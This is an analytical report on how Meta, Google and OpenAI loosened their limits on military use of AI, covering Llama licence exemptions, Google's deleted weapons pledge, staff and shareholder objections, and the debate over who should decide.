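Public documents show that Meta did not write the exemption into the Llama licence. It could instead have given each user separate permission or simply announced the exemption. The licence for Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024, requires users to follow the acceptable use policy, and the policies contain no exemption for any government. The Llama 3 policy on Meta's developer site in August 2026 still had the military clause in full. So does the policy for Llama 4, a family of models from 2025, in the copy kept by ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences. Meta revised the text between Llama 3 and Llama 4, adding a rule against removing a model's safety measures but no exemption for governments.

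The documents suggest that Meta gave permission separately from the licence. In its FAQ, Meta tells any "government agency, government partner, or other entity" to email a detailed request if the licence or policy prohibits its intended use. Meta says it will consider these requests "on a case-by-case basis". The page is undated and does not show how Meta dealt with Lockheed or Oracle in 2024, but companies of that size would probably have wanted written permission before building on a model whose terms forbade their business. No public record shows what any such permission allows.

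These forms would protect a contractor to different degrees. If the exception were in the licence, any contractor could cite the public text, including a small subcontractor that Meta had never heard of. Meta would have to edit that text publicly to withdraw the exception, and a contractor that had already downloaded the model could argue that the terms it originally accepted still applied.

A separate permission protects its holder for the uses and period it covers. Meta could refuse to renew one company's permission without changing the others, and the public might never find out. Meta could also attach conditions, such as a ban on using Llama to select targets, though there is no sign that it has.

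A contractor relying only on the announcement would have a blog post as its permission. A court would probably be reluctant to let Meta sue a company for doing what Meta had publicly invited it to do. But the post is vague about which uses it covers, and a company not named as a partner could not be sure that it counts as one of the "private sector partners" supporting an agency. Meta could also end the invitation with another post. Work already done would probably be safe, but a contractor halfway through a five-year programme could no longer rely on the invitation for the remaining work.

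In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the American government, announced an arrangement with Meta to make Llama easier for all federal departments to use. GSA (2025) said agencies would not have to negotiate individually. The arrangement does not change the published policy, so a department that wanted to use Llama for combat planning would still need to know that Meta had waived the military clause.

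Meta's policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 withhold the rights to their multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the European Union. A French defence contractor that wanted to analyse drone photographs with Llama 4 would therefore seem to need Meta to waive both the military ban and the EU restriction. Kaplan did not mention the EU restriction when he announced access for France, Germany and Italy.

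Meta would find it hard to withdraw a permission in practice, whatever its legal form. Governments can run Llama in their own secure facilities, which Kaplan presented as an advantage because sensitive data need not pass through an outside AI company. But this also means Meta cannot remotely cut off a user who breaks the terms. If it ended a permission, it would depend on the contractor to delete the model, and on the cooperation of a government that might prefer the contractor to keep it.

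### A limit on the technology or a choice of allies

The policy bans military use under a heading about death and bodily harm, a risk that does not depend on nationality. If Llama invents a detail in an intelligence summary, the mistake is as dangerous in a German headquarters as in a Polish one. Yet Meta's 2025 list included Germany and left out Poland, although both belong to NATO, whose institutions are on the list. On this argument, once Meta had waived the ban for chosen governments, the rule changed from a limit on the technology into mainly a foreign-policy choice about which armed forces to support, made by a private company in consultation with Washington.

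Meta's policy also forbids using Llama to operate critical infrastructure such as power grids, and Meta says in its FAQ that this rule applies to every company, "regardless of government certifications". A German electricity company with official approval may not run its grid with Llama, even though the German armed forces may use it for national security.

One defense of the distinction is that the danger of a military tool depends heavily on who holds it. An army is less likely to misuse a model if it has independent lawyers and answers to a free press and to courts that can punish its officers. Clegg and Kaplan both made a version of this point when they said that countries should use AI in line with international law and with a declaration on responsible military AI that the United States and many of its allies have endorsed. But they left this responsibility to the countries and did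 not make access conditional on meeting it. If Meta had been judging countries by their conduct, it could have published its criteria and let any government try to meet them.

Clegg's main argument was about competition. He expected a global standard for open AI models to emerge, as Linux and Android had in software, whether or not the United States took part, and China was investing heavily in open models of its own. He argued that America and other democracies would be better off if the world built on American models, and that military adoption would help by strengthening both the country's security and the models' position. Fortune interpreted the post as mainly an attempt to establish Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one. Meta has a commercial interest in that outcome, but others without that interest have argued along similar lines. An article in Just Security, a journal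 on law and national security, credits openly released software with much of America's current strength in technology.

The argument supports releasing open models better than it supports the exemption. Developers in Brazil or Indonesia can adopt Llama as a standard whether or not Lockheed Martin uses it. Meta also treated military access as separate from general access, since it continued to forbid military use by other countries. To justify the exemption, Meta would have to argue that these particular governments should have better military tools, which is a foreign policy judgement. That judgement may be sound, but critics object to Meta making it.

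The practical argument, that the ban restricted only people who obeyed it, is also not a reason to limit the exemption to the countries Meta chose. The ban would restrict a Polish or Indian defence company with careful lawyers in the same way, so the argument supports dropping the ban altogether.

### Newer models and newer military work

In August 2026 Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, without the ban. It comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed this as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for a version that runs on home computers, lists unlawful use, including breaches of trade law, as out of scope, but does not list military use. The card also refers developers to a usage policy, though as Klyman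 pointed out, model cards are not enforceable contracts. Unless users separately accept that policy, breaking it would not breach the licence.

This puts Lockheed Martin and the Chinese army under the same licence terms. If Chinese military researchers built a new ChatBIT on Muse Glimmer, American trade law might still forbid it, but Meta could no longer say it breached a military ban in the licence. Meta may have accepted looser terms because it judged the model unlikely to enable materially new threats. But Muse Glimmer is far more capable than the 13-billion-parameter Llama behind ChatBIT. It can also carry out long tasks with software tools on a single machine without a network connection, which would be useful to soldiers in the field.

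Meta has kept more control over the Muse models that it hosts itself. According to a comparison by ConductAtlas, its terms of 5 August 2026 require customers to follow a separate acceptable use policy unless "expressly permitted by Meta" to do otherwise. The contract therefore lets Meta make exceptions, which Llama's never did. The terms also allow Meta to retain and examine what customers send in order to detect violations, so it can enforce its rules in a way it cannot with downloaded weights. When Muse Glimmer was released, Meta was also planning an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, one of its stronger models, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. The licence for Muse Spark 1.2 will matter more than Muse Glimmer's because users will be able to do more with the model.

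Meta has also moved from allowing military use to making military equipment. In 2025 it was working with Anduril on wearable devices for American soldiers, including what Social Media Today described as augmented- and virtual-reality helmets. Kaplan called the programme the largest effort of its kind to give soldiers "enhanced perception and decision-making capabilities". He also described a pilot project with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command that would use AI and virtual reality to speed up routine repairs. The Llama policy has little bearing on the helmets because it binds people who license the model from Meta and doesn't limit what Meta builds.

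Reports conflict on whether Meta has a 2026 agreement to supply AI models to the Pentagon, but it most likely does not. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to use their technology on its classified networks. The South China Morning Post listed them as Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. *Pentagon Strikes Deal With 7 AI Labs for Classified Systems* (gentic.news, 2026) included Meta, but the site labels the article as AI-generated, and it also included Anthropic, which was not part of the deals. On 31 August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its general AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

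Another agreement may have added to the confusion. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that in June 2026 the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for government review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. The agreement covered testing models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, not supplying them to the armed forces.

Meta's technology can still reach the Pentagon through other companies. In May 2026 Scale AI won a $500 million contract to help the department sift data and make decisions, five times the size of its previous deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Scale was adapting Llama for national security teams in 2024 and may still be using it, or may have switched to another developer's model. Either Scale or the Pentagon can also download Muse Glimmer and run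 it on a classified network without an agreement with Meta, which would have no way of knowing.

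## February 2025: Google removes its list of applications it would not pursue

On 4 February 2025, Google rewrote its AI principles and removed the section "AI applications we will not pursue". Its four items covered weapons, surveillance, breaches of international law and technologies likely to cause overall harm. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found the section in an Internet Archive copy from 30 January.

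Meta had kept its ban on military use but exempted selected governments. Google's list had limited what the company itself would build for any customer, so removing it widened what Google could build for all of them.

### The old and new wording

One of the seven objectives in Google's 2018 principles committed the company to proceed where it believed the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". Google also listed applications for which it would not design or deploy AI. The list applied "in addition to the above objectives", so it ruled out a project even if the benefits were large.

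Google arranged the 2025 text under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It kept the test that weighs benefits against risks, placing it under "bold innovation", and dropped the second test.

| Subject | 2018 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | No technologies likely to cause it; where the risk was material, Google would proceed "only where" it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | Develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
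| Weapons | None whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people | No mention |
| Surveillance | None that violated "internationally accepted norms" | No mention, apart from a general promise to promote privacy and security |
| International law and human rights | No technologies "whose purpose contravenes" widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms "to align with" those principles, user goals and social responsibility |
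| Human control | AI technologies "subject to appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

International law and human rights used to limit which applications Google would pursue. In the new text, Google lists them after "user goals" among several things its internal procedures should align with, and does not rank them. If the user is an air force choosing targets, its goals may conflict with the rights of people living near those targets, and the text includes no guidance for a reviewer who has to decide between them.

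The new wording covers more in one respect. The old item applied only to a technology's purpose, so it did not rule out a tool built for a lawful purpose, even if customers regularly used it to violate people's rights. Google could catch such uses through the due diligence mentioned in the new wording, if it does this thoroughly and can see what customers are doing.

The 2025 promise of human oversight covers how Google develops AI, from design through testing to deployment, so Google's own reviewers could supply the oversight. It does not require a soldier to approve each strike. The 2018 promise came a little closer to such a requirement because it applied to the technologies themselves, although Google never explained what "appropriate" meant in either promise.

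Google also dropped a promise to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications". In 2018 it had listed factors for judging likely uses, including how easily somebody could adapt a technology for harm. Of these factors, only the distinction between general-purpose tools and custom work reappeared in 2025, in the blog post that accompanied the new principles.

### Drone footage and missile guidance under each text

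Under a list of exclusions, a reviewer rejects any project of a listed type, however large its benefits. A reviewer who instead weighs benefits against harms has to estimate what each project would do, and no type of project is ruled out in advance. A proposal rejected one year may be approved the next because circumstances have changed.

Google's software for Project Maven labeled vehicles and people in drone footage, and people disagreed over whether the old test allowed such work. Google nearly settled the question in June 2018, in remarks to The Verge that TechYes reproduced. It said the principles would hypothetically have permitted the work because its purposes were "non-offensive", but a company representative called it too close for comfort. The representative also said that Google would probably have stayed out of the project if it had published the principles earlier, which suggests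 that it then meant to avoid even some work the principles allowed.

Under the 2025 text, a reviewer would weigh the project's benefits against its risks. It would let analysts get through more footage and perhaps spot a child whom a tired analyst would miss. But a wrong label could lead to a wrong strike, and faster analysis could lead to more strikes. If analysts checked the labels, the project would probably pass. It probably also passed the old test as written, so in this case Google mostly gave up its promise to keep more distance than that test required.

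The difference is much larger for a missile component, such as software that recognises a target in the last seconds of flight and corrects the missile's course. The 2018 list excluded such software because its principal purpose is to directly help injure people. A reviewer could not have approved it even if convinced that a more accurate missile would kill fewer bystanders.

Under the 2025 text, the same reviewer can make that argument and may win. The reference to international law does not exclude the component, because armies may lawfully use guided missiles against military targets. Google could provide human oversight by testing the software before delivery. Anyone at Google who opposed the project would have to show that the risks were too large, perhaps because the software might mistake a bus for a troop carrier or because Google would never learn how the customer used it.

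The old text is harder to apply to an interceptor, a missile that destroys other missiles. Kelleher complained in 2018 that it was unclear which weapons had injury as their principal purpose. If that condition applied to "weapons", Google could have written guidance software for an interceptor, because its purpose is to protect people from rockets. If the condition applied only to "other technologies", the list excluded every weapon. The stricter reading fits Pichai's statement, in the same post as the list, that Google was "not developing AI for use in weapons".

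The interceptor is a good example for anyone who prefers weighing benefits against harms, because it would do well in that comparison but a strict list would forbid it. Hassabis argued in *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, that it was unrealistic to fix bright lines years in advance, because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He was discussing a safety charter for DeepMind, but the reasoning also applies to the weapons item. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind after Google agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work, quotes the remark in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

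Google could have allowed work on interceptors by adding an exception for defensive systems. Instead, it deleted the whole item, which also reopened the question of whether it would work on missiles aimed at people.

A list is also easier to use for people who have no part in the decision. An engineer who discovered that her team was writing missile software could have pointed to the weapons item and asked her managers to justify the work. To object now, she has to dispute their estimate of benefits and risks, which may rest on information about the customer that she has never seen. Human Rights Watch (2025) said it was unclear how far Google had followed its old principles, but that workers could at least cite them. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* recalled that Google workers and Palestinian activists cited them in September 2022, in a protest against Project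 Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with the Israeli government. The list gave the protesters grounds to object, but Google kept the contract.

### The announcement and its reasons

Hassabis, by then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new principles in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. Most of the post was about the company's annual report on responsible AI and a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for handling dangerous abilities in its most advanced models. Hassabis and Manyika wrote under the heading "Updating AI Principles" that Google was revising the principles "to focus on three core tenets". They did not mention the list or its removal.

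Their first reason was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people used and countless organisations were building on. Meanwhile, other bodies had written their own rules, including the G7 group of wealthy democracies and the International Organization for Standardization. Google now based its annual report on a risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency.

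They also wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". They called on like-minded companies and governments to cooperate on AI that would keep people safe, help the world economy grow and strengthen national security.

These reasons explain why Google might want to work more closely with governments, but not why it had to remove the list, which had never stopped it from taking on other military work, such as cybersecurity. The list was an obstacle only if Google wanted projects that the list ruled out, or thought that the list discouraged customers whose projects were allowed. Hassabis and Manyika did not say which applied. Outside standards do not replace the list either. The NIST framework, for example, is a method for managing risk that an organisation can apply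 to any AI system, including one in a missile.

Google refers to democracy only in the post. The 2025 principles do not mention democracies or any particular country, so on paper Google would weigh a request from an authoritarian government the same way as one from the American government. Google may well intend to treat them differently, and American export law would stop some sales, but Meta at least named the governments it was prepared to help.

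The post made two commitments that were firmer than the principles themselves. Google would focus on work "consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would "always" evaluate specific projects by asking whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Hassabis and Manyika added that Google still had product policies and terms of use, which prohibited things such as illegal use. Those rules apply to customers, whereas the weapons item was a promise about Google's own conduct.

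Reporters noticed the deletion within a day. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) compared the page with screenshots of the earlier version and reported in Bloomberg's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that the passage was no longer visible. Tiku and De Vynck, at The Washington Post, relied on the Internet Archive. Accounts differ over who was first. TechCrunch's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* credited Bloomberg, while Shacknews' *Google removes pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* credited the Post.

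Google left Pichai's 2018 post online. It added a note directing readers to the new principles, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Quietly Lifts Ban on AI Use for Surveillance and Weapons*. Readers could therefore compare the two versions if they knew of the old post, but those who saw only the announcement would have had no reason to do so.

### Objections from rights groups and staff

Matt Mahmoudi, who researches AI for Amnesty International, called the change a dangerous precedent in the organisation's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025). In remarks carried by Computer Weekly, he said it enabled Google to sell products for mass surveillance, target-generation software, and drones built for semi-automated "signature strikes", which are attacks on people, often unidentified, whose behaviour fits a pattern. The drones are his clearest example because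 the old list plainly excluded them. Target-generation software raises the same dispute as Project Maven, so Google might have argued before 2025 that the list allowed it to sell such software.

Human Rights Watch took the episode as proof that voluntary guidelines cannot substitute for enforceable law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced its promises with "imprecise commitments". The table above supports this objection for weapons and surveillance. The old text was also vague in places, most obviously where it referred to "internationally accepted norms" without naming them.

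Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the removal erased the work of many people at the company. She expected Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". Some Google workers were particularly worried about custom products for militaries. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by technology workers against Project Nimbus, asked whether Google would now openly build custom AI for them. Such work would involve Google's engineers more directly in war than selling militaries standard cloud services does.

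Elke Schwarz, who teaches political theory at Queen Mary University of London, was not surprised by the change, because Google already supplied the American military with cloud services. She found it more telling that Google felt it could do so without a significant backlash. In 2018, thousands of Google employees had signed a petition against a single military contract.

Google said little to reporters about the change at the time. A spokesperson sent Bloomberg the blog post, and did the same when AFP asked for comment, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). A spokesperson declined to answer Tiku and De Vynck's specific questions about weapons and surveillance. Google did not respond when Computer Weekly asked whether it intended to place any limits on national security applications.

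### Hassabis's defence and Turner's reply

Hassabis gave a fuller answer in April 2025, in the TIME interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*. Perrigo (2025) asked him about the condition he had secured when Google bought DeepMind, and whether he had compromised on military use to get the chance to build human-level AI. Hassabis did not think so, and said Google had updated its policy partly because the world had become much more dangerous and Google could no longer take for granted that democratic values would win.

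He then said, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental point had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there". He also argued that openly released models had made much of the technology a commodity that anyone could use for anything. Google planned to focus its custom work on what it did best, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. Those plans partly address the fear about building weapons to order, but Hassabis described them in an interview, and Google has put no such limit in its principles.

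Turner replied in 2026, in the essay explaining his resignation. He wrote that weighing benefits against harms is "not a principle", because a principle is a commitment made in advance "so that you can't talk yourself out of it later". He also thought Hassabis had contradicted himself, since nobody can remove prohibitions from a set of principles and then claim that nothing has changed.

The 2018 and 2025 principles support part of what Hassabis said. The 2018 version included the test of weighing benefits against risks twice, among the objectives and in the item on overall harm. The new version still refers to international law and human rights, though more loosely. But Hassabis was wrong about weapons and surveillance. Google had excluded both "in addition to" the objectives, with no provision for approving a weapon if its benefits were large enough. Weighing benefits against risks was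 one of the tests in 2018 and became the main one only when Google deleted the list.

Perhaps Hassabis thinks Google wrote the list by weighing competing considerations in 2018, and that the same principle led to a different result in a more dangerous world. This would fit a TIME profile that reported him as saying DeepMind had changed its stance in response to geopolitical reality. But readers in 2018 could not have known that the promise about weapons was provisional, except from a general warning that Google would adapt its approach over time.

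Turner is right about the contradiction, but the public record does not establish his claim that Hassabis removed the prohibitions. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, and Google has not said who made the decision.

Turner's claim that weighing benefits against risks is not a principle is too strong. University ethics boards weigh an experiment's risks against its benefits, and they turn studies down. They can do this because they are independent of the researchers and follow published criteria. Google's 2025 text has neither safeguard. It does not name who does the weighing, define a benefit or require Google to publish its reasons. Because the company judges its own projects, the test can justify almost any decision, which is the practical part of Turner's complaint.

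Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although the Pentagon had already picked its entry to go forward. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but Turner cites a Bloomberg report that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Either way, Google stayed out of a project much like the missile component, which counts against Mitchell's prediction so far. But the public has not seen the review, and Google could approve a similar project under the same text.

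Turner accepted that the review had some force but raised a different problem. Google has to know about an operation to weigh its benefits and harms, and the classified agreement it signed in 2026 lets the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose, including in operations that nobody will tell Google about.

This is his best argument, though the old list would have had nearly the same weakness. Gemini is Google's general-purpose model, and its principal purpose is not to injure people, so selling it to the Pentagon would probably have passed the 2018 test. If the Pentagon had built Gemini into a targeting system and opponents had found out, the words "or implementation" might have given them grounds to object. The list was much better suited to stopping Google from making a weapon than to stopping a customer from making a general model part of one.

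### Who had a say in the change

The 2018 principles did not require Google to follow any procedure before changing them, such as giving notice or holding a vote of staff, shareholders or an outside body. In 2018 Pichai had promised only "a commitment to internal and external engagement", without saying whom Google would consult or about what.

Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, said in the union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025) that the company had dropped its commitment "without input from its employees or the broader public". The union represents only some of Google's workers, and managers may have consulted others privately, but Hassabis and Manyika mentioned no consultation in their post.

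Two weeks after the change, three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They asked why Google had removed the limit on weapons and whether it was already developing anything that could count as a weapon. They also asked Google to commit to consulting workers, experts and affected communities before any development that conflicted with the 2018 principles. They asked for a reply by 7 March, but the letter did not legally oblige Google to answer.

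Alphabet, Google's parent company, had a board committee whose charter included oversight of human and civil rights. Neither the post nor the new principles mention a review by that committee. Alphabet has since removed this duty from the charter, according to ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that presses companies on social issues. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in an investor network's database, dates the amendment to October 2025. The entry also describes a shareholder proposal for the 2026 annual meeting that would have made the committee formally responsible for overseeing AI and its risks to human rights. Alphabet opposed the proposal.

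Shareholders had made a milder request in 2025, asking for an independent report on how Alphabet checks whether customers' military, surveillance or censorship uses contribute to human rights abuses in conflict zones. The proposal won 4.50% of the vote, according to PRI. Neither proposal asked Google to restore the list.

Such proposals have little chance of passing if the founders oppose them, because the founders' special shares carry ten votes each. The founders held 52.9% of the voting power at the 2026 meeting while owning less than a fifth of the company's economic value, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*. If they held a similar share in 2025 and voted against the report, only about one in ten of the remaining votes supported it, so most other shareholders did not want it either. Even broad support from other shareholders would not have been enough.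 A 2026 proposal to give every share one vote failed with 31.2% of the vote, or roughly two-thirds of the votes that the founders did not control.

Google's founders could probably have insisted on keeping the list. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023, said in an interview quoted by Turner that the reversal particularly disappointed him because he knew that co-founder Sergey Brin disliked military use of AI. There is no public sign that Brin tried to stop the reversal.

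## Why the companies revised their rules, and whether they were right to

OpenAI, Meta and Google all loosened their limits within about thirteen months. Commentators and the companies themselves have offered at least six explanations, none of which fits all three cases. Most rest on inference, because no company has published the internal discussions behind its decision. In the table, "stated" means the company gave the reason itself, and "inferred" means outsiders based it on timing or incentives.

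| Explanation | OpenAI, January 2024 | Meta, November 2024 | Google, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence revenue | Inferred | Weak, since Llama was free | Inferred |
| Rivalry with China | Not a stated reason | Stated | Stated, as global competition |
| Pressure from the Trump administration | Too early | Too early | Inferred |
| Imitation of competitors | Weak, since it moved first | Inferred | Inferred |
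| Weaker staff leverage | No evidence | No evidence | Inferred |
| A ban that covered too much | Stated | Inferred | Weak, since the list allowed most military work |

### Defence revenue and the example of competitors

The contracts were small compared with the companies' sales. OpenAI's Pentagon contract of June 2025 was worth up to $200 million, when the company's sales were running at about $10 billion a year. Google won a contract with the same ceiling a month later. Its parent, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, or $200 million every five hours. Meta took in about $165 billion that year, almost all of it from advertising. It gave Llama away, so it stood to earn little directly from the exemption.

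A contract of that size would have mattered more to OpenAI in January 2024, when its sales were running at most at about $2 billion a year. But OpenAI did not win one for another seventeen months, and the only Pentagon work it mentioned when it deleted the ban was the cybersecurity project with DARPA.

Google's history also suggests that money alone doesn't explain the change. JEDI, the cloud contract it stopped pursuing in 2018, would have averaged up to $1 billion a year when Google's whole cloud business had sales of less than $6 billion. Google might not have won, but it gave up a chance at far more, relative to the size of its cloud business, than the 2025 contract offered.

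The revenue explanation is more convincing if it concerns future sales. A Google employee of more than twenty years argued in The Nation (2025) that companies like Google had saturated their consumer and business markets and saw defence budgets as the next source of profit. That is plausible, since the Pentagon spends more than $800 billion a year and a supplier known for withdrawing from projects may lose ordinary contracts too. But the employee inferred the motive from the incentive, and that incentive also existed throughout the years when Google kept its list of prohibited uses.

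Imitation may explain part of what Meta and Google did, but it cannot explain why OpenAI went first, although OpenAI's new wording resembled the rules Anthropic already had. Common Dreams wrote that Google did not want to be left behind. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* described Google as following Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which it said had removed their restrictions in 2024, though Meta had actually kept its ban and made exceptions. Neither article cites anyone who took part in Google's decision.

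Competitors' moves probably mattered mostly by reducing the criticism a company could expect for changing its rules. A company that drops a limit alone attracts all the criticism, whereas the third to do so can point to the other two. Google could use that defence in 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. By then, OpenAI had faced customer boycotts over its own classified deal. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company seemed to hope people had moved on and would accept such deals as normal.

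### China and the change of president

Meta and Google both gave international competition as a reason. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely suited.

This argument may well be sincere, but it does little to explain the timing. Days before Google adopted its list in 2018, The Intercept (2018) reported that the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, had described winning the global race to adopt AI as being as important as nuclear weapons were in the 1940s. Google knew about the race and still promised not to build weapons. The world had changed by 2024, as National Review argued that year, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Iran's attacks on Israel and China's ambitions. Those changes help to explain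 why the argument was better received, though OpenAI did not make it when deleting its ban.

For Meta, rivalry with China was also a domestic political problem, because the Reuters report on ChatBIT had prompted a call in Congress for export controls on AI. Meta responded to the report by saying that one outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, thought that reactions like the one in Congress partly motivated the exemption. On that view, Meta let the Pentagon use Llama partly to protect its freedom to offer the model to everyone else.

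The change of president in January 2025 cannot explain all three revisions. OpenAI deleted its ban a year before Donald Trump returned to office. Meta announced its exemption the day before the election, when its partners were already at work. The Biden administration was encouraging national security agencies to adopt AI, but there is no public sign that it threatened any developer that held back.

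Of the three companies, only Google changed its rules at a time consistent with the new administration's influence. It published the new principles fifteen days after the inauguration, which Pichai attended. Fortune (2025) noted that Google dropped its diversity hiring targets the same week, another change that the new administration would have welcomed. An opinion writer in Business Standard (2025) blamed the new principles on a very hot market and an administration that companies do not refuse.

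Geoffrey Hinton suggested the same motive in an April 2025 interview quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He said he had no inside information but "could speculate" that Google feared ill treatment if it would not make weapons for the United States. Google had reasons to want the administration's goodwill, including the government's antitrust cases against it, but nobody has produced a demand, a threat or a witness from early 2025, so this remains a guess. The documented threats came in 2026, when the Pentagon tried to force Anthropic to drop its limits. They are much better evidence about why Google signed a classified contract in April 2026 than about why it deleted its list fourteen months earlier.

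### Staff leverage at Google

In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its Pentagon contract for Project Maven and published its AI principles. The employees' petition had 3,100 signatures in early April, according to C4ISRNET's *Clash of cultures?*, and eventually about 4,000. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter of support. The Intercept counted nearly a dozen resignations at the start of June, and The Next Web later put the number at 12 or more, so reports of "dozens" seem too high.

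The protests of 2026 were smaller. By 27 April, more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter against the classified Pentagon contract, according to The News International (2026). Nolan reported that the total reached about 1,000 by early May. Alphabet had also grown from about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 to about 190,000, so nearly 5% of the workforce signed the Maven petition and about 0.5% signed the 2026 letter.

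These figures exaggerate the change in opinion. The Maven petition circulated for weeks, and the whole company had heard about the work it opposed. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that in 2026 many colleagues did not know about the contract because Google had never clearly told them. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Dissent also remained strong at DeepMind, which builds the models. In 2024 nearly 200 people there, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, according to Slashdot's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*. That is about the same share as signed the Maven petition across Google in 2018, but Google kept the contracts.

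Much of the decline came before Google dropped its list in February 2025, so the timing is consistent with this explanation. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in early 2023, and in April 2024 it fired workers after a protest in which some occupied the office of its cloud division's chief executive. One protester told Reason (2024) that the firings were a huge escalation in how Google treated criticism from staff. Weak opposition made the list easier to drop, but it doesn't explain why Google wanted to drop it. It also doesn't explain the changes at OpenAI or Meta, whose bans did not come from staff protests.

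Employees still had some influence, because Pentagon officials remembered that Google had backed out in 2018. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some of those officials hesitated to rely on Google in case it did so again. If officials had the same worry in early 2025, Google had a reason to remove the list even if no particular contract required it, since the deletion would show that it had become a dependable supplier. This explanation is an inference, though it is consistent with everything Google has said.

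### Bans that covered too much

OpenAI gave this reason when it cited the DARPA project, and the timing is consistent with it. But the project does not explain why OpenAI deleted the whole item. Meta's ban was at least as broad as OpenAI's.

The explanation fits Google badly because its list never excluded military customers. When Google withdrew from JEDI in 2018, it said it would have bid for parts of the work if the Pentagon had not insisted on a single supplier, according to GZERO Media.

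The most likely explanation therefore differs by company. OpenAI had an overbroad rule and a customer it wanted to work with. Meta needed political support for open models. Google had long been interested in government work, and by early 2025 it had little to lose by dropping its promise, since its rivals had already committed to military work. It also had a new administration to please, and the biggest open question about motive is how much this influenced its decision.

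### Whether governments or companies should decide

A company can make the right change for self-interested reasons. The best argument for all three revisions is that decisions about force belong to elected governments. Voters can remove a president who starts a bad war, but not a chief executive like Mark Zuckerberg. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so a shared rule among them could stop an army from doing something the legislature has allowed. Reason's writer made the same argument about Google's protesters, saying they should not run the company, let alone defence policy. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* adds that democracies have a right to defend themselves and that their citizens should support those who defend them.

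But choosing when to use force is different from choosing what to sell. A government may decide to build autonomous weapons, but that decision doesn't entitle it to every company's products. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against such weapons for years, said at a conference in February 2026 that a company should be able to refuse to sell for a particular purpose without facing economic destruction. If legislators think a product is indispensable, they can pass a law requiring companies to supply it and answer to voters for that law.

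Elected lawmakers have also decided less than the argument assumes, so a company that defers to the government on autonomous weapons or surveillance is mostly deferring to officials who write their own rules. As Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, the Pentagon's requirement for rigorous testing of autonomous weapons is an internal directive, not a statute, so the department can revise it without Congress. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and use AI to combine it into detailed profiles, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

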